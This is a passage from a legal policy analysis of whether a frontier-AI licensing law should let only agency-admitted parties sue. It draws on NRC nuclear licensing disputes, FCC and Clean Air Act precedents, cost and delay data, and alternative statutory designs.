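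If the developer had already withdrawn the old model, the judge might dismiss the case as moot, meaning a ruling would no longer make any practical difference. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to be decided and are likely to affect the same challenger again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court applied it to government contracts that had lasted less than two years. The drug research company could use the exception if the regulator was likely to put the same condition on the next model. The court could then decide whether the condition was lawful, and the regulator would have to follow that ruling in later licenses. A complaint about one model's unusual test results would be less likely to recur.

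Publication of the weights would not necessarily end the case either. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a dispute over tapes was not moot even though the government had already obtained copies, because a court could still order the government to return or destroy them. A judge in an AI case could cancel the license, which would make it unlawful for the developer to keep offering the weights or to run the model as a paid service. But people who had already downloaded the weights would not be parties to the lawsuit, so the order would not bind them unless the licensing law also restricted possession or use. Copies abroad would probably stay in circulation whatever the court decided.

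## Should access to court depend on admission by the agency?

When Scalia interpreted the Hobbs Act in 1983, he left it to Congress to judge whether limiting lawsuits to parties in the agency's proceeding was good policy. Lawmakers who created a frontier AI license would have to make that judgment again. It depends partly on facts, such as how fairly an agency screens its opponents and how long hearings take, and nuclear licensing provides some evidence on both.

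### The case for requiring admission

Supporters of the requirement rely on four premises:

1. Objections should reach the agency's experts first, so that they can test them and leave a record for the judges.
2. Courts decide better when the agency has already narrowed the dispute.
3. A company that wins a license should know soon whether it can rely on it.
4. If opponents can sue without having taken part, some will hold an argument back and use delay as a veto.

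In *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste*, Haemer (2025) appeals to the principle that people should use an agency's own procedures before they go to court. He writes that Texas could have put its legal argument to the NRC first. (Haemer teaches atomic energy law and has worked in the nuclear industry, in and out of government, for over four decades.) An agency that hears an objection early can correct a mistake more easily or explain why there isn't one. But people can inform the agency's experts without becoming parties, as Texas and Fasken did when they commented on the environmental impact statement (EIS). If a licensing board admits an objection, it tests it more thoroughly than the staff do in a written reply, because the board takes evidence and has to rule. On a point of law, such as whether the NRC may license private storage at all,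 the agency's engineers have little to add.

A contention also gives a later court a specific dispute to decide, because the opponent has identified an error on a particular page and both sides have submitted evidence. The court loses that benefit when the agency refuses the contention, because the appeal is then about the refusal. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Fasken's appeal, for example, did not address whether the site was safe. Courts also routinely review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) when no one has screened the challengers, and they keep those cases manageable by relying on the agency's record.

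Companies reasonably want an early, secure license. The lawsuit over ISP's license ended four years after the NRC issued it. A clear party rule should shorten later cases, as it did when the Fifth Circuit dismissed Holtec's opponents in two pages. But most of the security comes from the 60-day deadline. If any affected person could sue within 60 days, the company would still know who its challengers were once the deadline passed.

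The worry about delay is the most serious of the four. A lawsuit can hurt a project even if no judge suspends the license, because lenders may not finance one whose license a court could later cancel. Fasken told the NRC in 2018 that the Nuclear Waste Policy Act did not allow the license, but Texas questioned the agency's power only once the case was in court, which is what supporters of the rule fear. Congress has another way to prevent such late objections. For many rules under the Clean Air Act, a court may hear only objections that someone raised "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period, and commenting does not require the agency's permission.

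These premises therefore support a duty to object early much better than they support letting the agency decide whose objections count. Admission adds a filter for weak claims, which saves judges and applicants time if the agency runs it well.

### The case against

Critics doubt that an agency will admit opponents who could later sue over its licenses. Pacific Legal Foundation counts eleven would-be intervenors in the ISP proceeding and says that the NRC denied them all. That is slightly unfair, because the licensing board did admit a Sierra Club contention, which stood until ISP supplied the missing lizard studies. Still, no outside opponent was left who could sue over the license, which is the danger Gorsuch meant when he wrote of a fox and a henhouse.

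The usual reply is that the staff who review an application do not decide who may oppose it. The NRC stresses that independent legal and technical judges preside over contested hearings, and a court can review their refusals to admit a challenger. Since 1976 the NRC has also gone beyond what the statute requires by allowing boards to admit people who lack standing but could contribute to the proceeding. But Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) reports that boards rarely did so and that the agency proposed in March 2026 to abolish the practice.

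That reply answers the charge of bad faith, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the test is too strict. Even honest judges who apply a strict test will tend to admit opponents with experts and lawyers and turn away the rest.

A broadcasting case supports both sides, because it shows that an appeal against exclusion can succeed but can take years. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and Black residents of Jackson, Mississippi, tried to contest the renewal of a television station's license, accusing the station of racial discrimination in its programming. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to let them intervene. The D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to admit them in 1966, and when the agency renewed the license anyway, the court vacated the renewal in 1969. The challenge took two appeals and five years, by which time a frontier model would be long out of date.

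#### The unequal position of applicant and public

An applicant is always a party, so it can go to court if the agency refuses the license, but outsiders whom the agency has not admitted cannot go to court if it grants the license. Suppose judges would overturn one in five of the decisions they reviewed, whichever way the agency had ruled. If every rejected applicant sued and no outsider could, a refusal would have a 20 percent chance of being overturned and a grant would have none. An official who dislikes losing in court would then have a reason to grant the license in a close case.

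Real officials worry about more than losing appeals. An official who approves a reactor that later melts down will suffer far more than one who loses an appeal, and fear of a meltdown pushes officials toward caution. Applicants are also reluctant to sue an agency whose goodwill they need. When the NRC denied an application from the reactor company Oklo in January 2022 for lack of information, the company began preparing a new one.

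Politics probably matters more than the courts do. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the House Appropriations Committee warned the NRC that it was not funding the agency to decide "whether nuclear energy should or should not continue to be developed", according to the NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*. The committee demanded monthly reports on licensing. President Trump's 2025 order on licensing deadlines applied similar pressure. The difference in access to court adds to this pressure, though nobody appears to have measured by how much. The problem could be worse for AI, because fear of blame would do less to restrain the agency. Investigators can trace a meltdown to one licensed plant, but they might never establish which of several models helped a criminal, let alone which approval was at fault.

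#### Money

Intervening is expensive. In March 2026, the NRC estimated that a petitioner spends an average of 1,950 hours on a contested proceeding under the old rules, at a blended rate of $296 an hour, or about $577,000 in total. It estimated that the applicant spends 3,925 hours at $459 an hour, or about $1.8 million. These figures are rough, because the agency has no data on what either side spends and assumed that petitioners put in about half the applicant's hours. But a community group that spent even a fifth of the average would need over $100,000, with no assurance that the board would admit it. In a 1981 policy statement, the Commission told its boards that having fewer resources "does not relieve that party of its hearing obligations".

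Supporters of the rule can answer that lawsuits are expensive too. Without the admission requirement, challengers would still have to pay for experts such as hydrologists, because a court would also want evidence. This is true of factual objections, but a purely legal objection needs only a lawyer, so the money spent on a contention, a Commission appeal and a separate court case over admission is mostly wasted.

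#### Critics and rivals

An AI regulator would deal repeatedly with the same few large developers. It would depend on them for access to their models, and its staff might come from them or hope to work for them. This could affect whom the agency admits to its proceedings even if no one acted corruptly. Officials who trusted a developer's confidential tests could easily conclude that an outside critic who had not seen the tests had failed to show a genuine dispute. A court reviewing the agency's refusal to admit the critic would decide only whether the refusal was reasonable.

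One danger of open access is that a large developer would contest every license its smaller rivals applied for. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court let a station appeal the license of a would-be competitor, reasoning that a business facing financial injury might be the only one with enough interest to point out the agency's legal errors. That is a good argument for hearing rivals, but some people who filed objections to broadcast licenses took money to withdraw them, and around 1990 the FCC limited such payments to the objector's legitimate expenses. Delay would be worth even more to a rival in AI, because a few months can be most of a model's commercial life.

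A party requirement does little to stop an incumbent from obstructing a rival's license, because the incumbent is the outsider best equipped to satisfy it. A big developer employs people who could write a detailed contention about a rival's safety tests. The NRC kept out Envirocare, a waste company that opposed its competitors' licenses, by ruling that a purely competitive interest did not count, not by applying the contention requirement. An AI law with a strict contention test and no limit on competitors might admit the incumbent and exclude the safety organization. Lawmakers worried about obstruction would do better to set short deadlines, keep the license in force during a lawsuit unless a judge orders otherwise, and ban payments for dropping a case.

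### How often the NRC admits opponents

The NRC says that over the past 20 years it has granted hearing requests in 60 percent of the proceedings in which anyone filed one. Based on that record, it forecasts the same rate for the coming years. Opponents nearly always requested hearings on early site permits and combined licenses for large reactors, and rarely on amendments to reactor licenses. Four of the eight combined licenses that the NRC granted for large reactors went through an evidentiary hearing on a contested issue.

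The 60 percent figure counts proceedings rather than petitioners, so it can make admission look easier than it is. If ten groups petition and the board accepts one contention from one of them, the whole proceeding counts as a success for outsiders. The ISP proceeding may well be in the 60 percent because of the Sierra Club's short-lived contention, even though no outsider had an admitted contention by the end.

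Most proposed contentions, however, fail, according to Pillsbury's *Comments on Proposed Rule, "Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings"* (2026). Pillsbury represents applicants and was arguing that they should not have to prepare full answers to claims the board will probably reject. The firm gives no percentage, but its lawyers have handled these cases for decades.

Neither measure shows whether the boards reject the right contentions. A high rejection rate could mean that opponents file many poor claims or that the test excludes good ones. To tell which, someone would have to check whether a sample of rejected contentions were correct, and no such study seems to exist.

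### How often opponents change the result

The NRC's 2026 analysis counts petitions and hearings but not the licenses that an opponent's case changed or stopped, so the evidence of such effects comes from individual cases.

In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois operate, after local groups contested the quality of its construction. An appeal board sent the case back, and the plant got its approval that October after more inspections and another hearing. In 1997 a board found that the NRC's staff had not properly considered how a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana would affect two mostly Black communities nearby. The Commission reversed part of that decision in 1998, but the company gave up the project the same year.

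The case closest to the Texas dispute involved Private Fuel Storage, the company that received the first license for a consolidated storage site, on tribal land in Utah. The state asked to intervene and was admitted as a party. It argued, among other things, that F-16 fighter jets from a nearby Air Force base might crash into the casks. In 2003 the licensing board agreed that the risk was too high. In 2005, after more evidence about what a crash would do to a cask, the board ruled for the company, two to one. Utah lost, but it had forced the company to study a danger that the original application had not settled, and as a party it could have asked a court to review the license.

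The largest effect came from a court ruling, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), in which the D.C. Circuit sided with opponents of a Maryland plant who argued that the agency was neglecting the new National Environmental Policy Act. The NRC's predecessor then had to carry out environmental reviews for every plant that was operating, under construction or awaiting a license. Cohen, in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, describes a "tremendous backlog" and a law that let the agency issue temporary operating licenses without a review for about a year. Supporters of open access can rightly cite the case as proof that outsiders make agencies obey the law, and developers can rightly cite it to show how heavily one lawsuit may burden an entire industry.

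### How much delay hearings cause

Cohen's 1979 article is the most careful of the older studies. She examined licensing cases from 1966 to 1978, with support from the National Science Foundation, the Brookings Institution and a Caltech laboratory, none of which had an obvious stake in the answer. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to 37.7 months for those filed in 1970, then fell to 26.8 months for those filed in 1973. Cohen concluded that long delays occurred mainly because the agency's staff were working through important safety and environmental questions they had not yet resolved, although members of the public had taken part in many of the delayed cases. Opponents who tried to stall with procedural maneuvers mostly failed. She warned that plans to streamline the process might therefore threaten safety.

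Others blamed the opponents more. The NRC's history of its admission tests quotes James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa, who wrote in 1981 that intervenors had on average lengthened licensing and raised utilities' costs. It reports that reactors entering the process in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to begin commercial operation, while applicants from 1970 could expect to need more than twelve years. Those periods include construction, so hearings account for only part of the increase. The history also quotes James Tourtellotte, an NRC lawyer who called the structure of the hearings a significant cause of delay. The agency then put Tourtellotte, who knew the hearings well but was hardly neutral, in charge of the task force that set out to revise its admission tests.

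Quirk had helped compile the case file that Cohen used, and the two conclusions are compatible. An intervenor may raise a problem that takes the staff a year to resolve, and whether the intervenor wasted that year depends on whether the problem was real.

Delay can be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1979 that each month's wait for a construction permit cost $3.6 million, about a third of one percent of the cost of building a plant. More complete estimates were about twice as high. At those rates, a year's delay would add roughly 4 to 8 percent to that cost. But a 1978 RAND study found that permit time probably had no significant effect on costs.

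In recent cases, much of the delay has come from the NRC's own scheduling. By the NRC's account, boards took about three and a half months to rule on a contention, and an evidentiary hearing took nine months or longer from start to decision. Before the hearing, an admitted contention could wait years for the staff to finish their review. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, says in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) that many of the longest steps in licensing result from procedural choices the Commission controls, including the format of hearings and the admission standards.

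The ISP case fits this pattern. The staff finished the environmental review almost two years after the board had ruled on the original petitions, and the license followed two months later. The excluded opponents kept filing motions, but there is no sign that they delayed the license. Admitting a determined state, however, can slow a project. Private Fuel Storage applied in 1997, faced Utah in hearings for years, and received its license in 2006.

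#### What the savings estimate measures

When the NRC proposed its new hearing rule in March 2026, it divided the expected savings of $51.7 million over five years as follows:

| Who saves | Savings, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|
| Applicants | $21.5 million |
| The NRC's judges and their support staff | $14.8 million |
| The NRC's technical staff and lawyers | $13.0 million |
| Petitioners | $2.7 million |

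The NRC subtracted $0.3 million, the cost of writing the rule. It expected 75 contested proceedings in that period, so the savings come to about $690,000 per proceeding, which is small beside the price of a reactor. The NRC multiplied hours of work by hourly rates, so its estimate leaves out the benefit to a company of opening a plant sooner and the cost of any safety problem that opponents miss because they have less time. Either could be much larger than the savings the agency published. The President had ordered the NRC to speed up its hearings, so the agency had an incentive to present the change as a saving.

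Commission chairman Ho Nieh said the final rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient", as Newsroom America reported. Industry lawyers had welcomed the proposed rule. Orrick wrote that hearings had sometimes led to long litigation over issues with little bearing on safety, but gave no count. Pillsbury expected opponents to seek delay by filing new contentions just before the deadline. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments* supported keeping the public's chance to raise concerns, but called for boards to apply the admission standards strictly to late contentions.

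Some of the same commentators also saw drawbacks for the public. Orrick warned that tight schedules and a requirement to hire lawyers could be hard on opponents with few resources. *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, supported faster hearings but objected that parts of the proposal sped them up by moving burdens earlier and limiting later access. These warnings carry some weight because they come from people who want more reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a public-interest critic, had made a similar complaint in its 1990 case.

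### Other ways to write the law

Congress has options besides keeping or abolishing the party requirement. The sample wording below is hypothetical. Every challenger in federal court would still need constitutional standing.

| Design | Sample wording | Effect on Texas and Fasken | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic party status for states | "A state becomes a party by filing a notice within 60 days of the application's publication." | Texas could have sued if it had filed the notice; no change for Fasken | States may sue for political reasons |
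| Party status for commenters | "Anyone who files a timely comment stating a specific objection is a party to the proceeding." | Both would have been parties | Thousands of potential challengers |
| Review for affected people who raised the issue | "Any person adversely affected by a license may, within 60 days, seek review of an objection that they raised with the agency." | Both could have challenged the site's dangers, but only Fasken could have argued that the law did not allow the license | Courts hear more factual disputes |
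| Public advocate | "An independent public advocate is a party to every licensing proceeding and may seek review of any license." | The advocate could have sued, and both could have asked to join | Salaries and experts; doubtful independence |
| Funding for intervenors | "The agency shall pay the reasonable costs of any intervenor that contributes substantially to its decision." | Probably none | Several million dollars a year for a program the size of the NRC's |
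| Protected access to test results | "Petitioners' lawyers and experts may inspect confidential test results, under a duty of secrecy, before objections are due." | Very little, since ISP's application was largely public | Leaks, and time to vet the experts |

#### States and commenters

States already get automatic status in electricity regulation, where a state utility commission becomes a party before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission just by filing a notice on time. Such a rule would not have helped Texas, because it still requires a timely notice and Texas took no action in 2018. Automatic status suits projects with a location, but people in every state could use a frontier model, so Congress would have to admit all 50 states or choose among them. It might choose those whose own AI laws the license would override, since they would also have the best claim to standing.

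Congress also opened the courts to commenters in the Clean Air Act. States that issue operating permits to large sources of air pollution must let anyone who took part in the public comment process seek review in state court. A similar AI law would give a safety organization an easy way to become a party, though it could still sue in federal court only if it had an injured member. If the regulator decided which comments were "specific" enough under the sample wording, it would again be choosing who could challenge it, so the law should leave that decision to the court.

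Party status might not have been enough for Texas even under this design. Its comments had not questioned the NRC's authority, so a court might have refused to let the state challenge that authority.

#### Raising the issue first

A rule letting affected people sue over objections they raised with the agency on time would serve the purposes of the party requirement better than the requirement itself does. The agency's experts would hear the objection first, the deadline would protect the developer, and opponents could not save an argument for court. The agency would have to answer the objection, but it could not prevent a judge from considering it by refusing to admit the person who raised it.

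This design would have stopped Texas from making the argument on which it won in the Fifth Circuit. Fasken could still have made that argument, because it had raised the objection in its 2018 motion to dismiss. Congress could add an exception for any claim that the agency lacked authority to issue the license. Texas could then have sued on that ground too, but so could anyone able to present an ordinary legal error as a lack of authority, which is what Judge Higginson feared. A narrower solution would let a challenger rely on an objection that anyone had raised, as Texas could have relied on Fasken's. This would also help someone who buys land beside a site after the comment deadline, and it would stop an agency from avoiding a good argument because the challenger in court was not the one who had raised it before the agency.

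An AI licensing law would also need to deal with dangers that people discover only after a model's release. The Clean Air Act offers a partial model for this too. If the grounds for an important objection to a rule arise after the comment period but before the deadline for going to court, the Environmental Protection Agency must reconsider the rule. A similar provision for AI with a 60-day deadline would cover only what outsiders learned in a model's first two months of use. A longer deadline would cover more problems but leave developers uncertain for longer.

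#### An advocate, and money for opponents

Of these designs, only a public advocate would guarantee an opponent in every case. The Postal Regulatory Commission has a similar officer, who represents the general public in its proceedings. In an AI proceeding, an advocate could speak for people whose fear of a catastrophe is too general to give them standing.

Going to court would be harder for the advocate. In a 1995 case about injured shipyard workers, the Supreme Court held that a federal official could not appeal as a "person adversely affected or aggrieved" just because she disagreed with a decision, so Congress would need to give the advocate an express right to sue. Judges might still doubt that one part of the executive branch can sue another. A President who favored a license could also press the advocate not to challenge it. The advocate would be useful even without a right to sue,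 because anyone who had that right could use the evidence and objections the advocate had put before the agency.

Funding would help petitioners with the cost of taking part. California's utility regulator pays intervenors who contribute substantially to its decisions, and utilities recover the money from their customers. Paying every petitioner's estimated costs under the NRC's old rules would have come to about $8.7 million a year, compared with the $27.0 million that applicants were expected to spend. But a 1992 appropriations law bars the NRC from compensating intervenors. The California approach also pays only after the work is done, so it doesn't help a group that cannot afford an expert at the start or that the agency refuses to admit. Paying in advance would help such groups, but it would also fund some weak petitions. Neither version would have changed much for Texas, which never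 petitioned, or for Fasken, which could afford to litigate for years.

#### Access to confidential tests

An AI license might be impossible to contest without better access to information, though such access would have made little difference in West Texas. The Department of Commerce, where the main AI bills would put the regulator, already handles a similar problem in trade cases. When American companies accuse foreign competitors of selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices, Commerce lets the companies' lawyers examine the competitors' confidential sales data under a protective order. The lawyers may not show the data to their clients, and the department can penalize those who do. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement to let a rival's outside lawyers and experts check test results without giving them to the rival. For the most dangerous material, such as instructions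 that defeat a model's safeguards, it could require experts to work at a secure site and take nothing away.

Vetting those experts would take time, and the NRC's new rule gives some opponents only 30 days to file. The period for objections would have to start when the experts received access, or it could run out while they waited for clearance.
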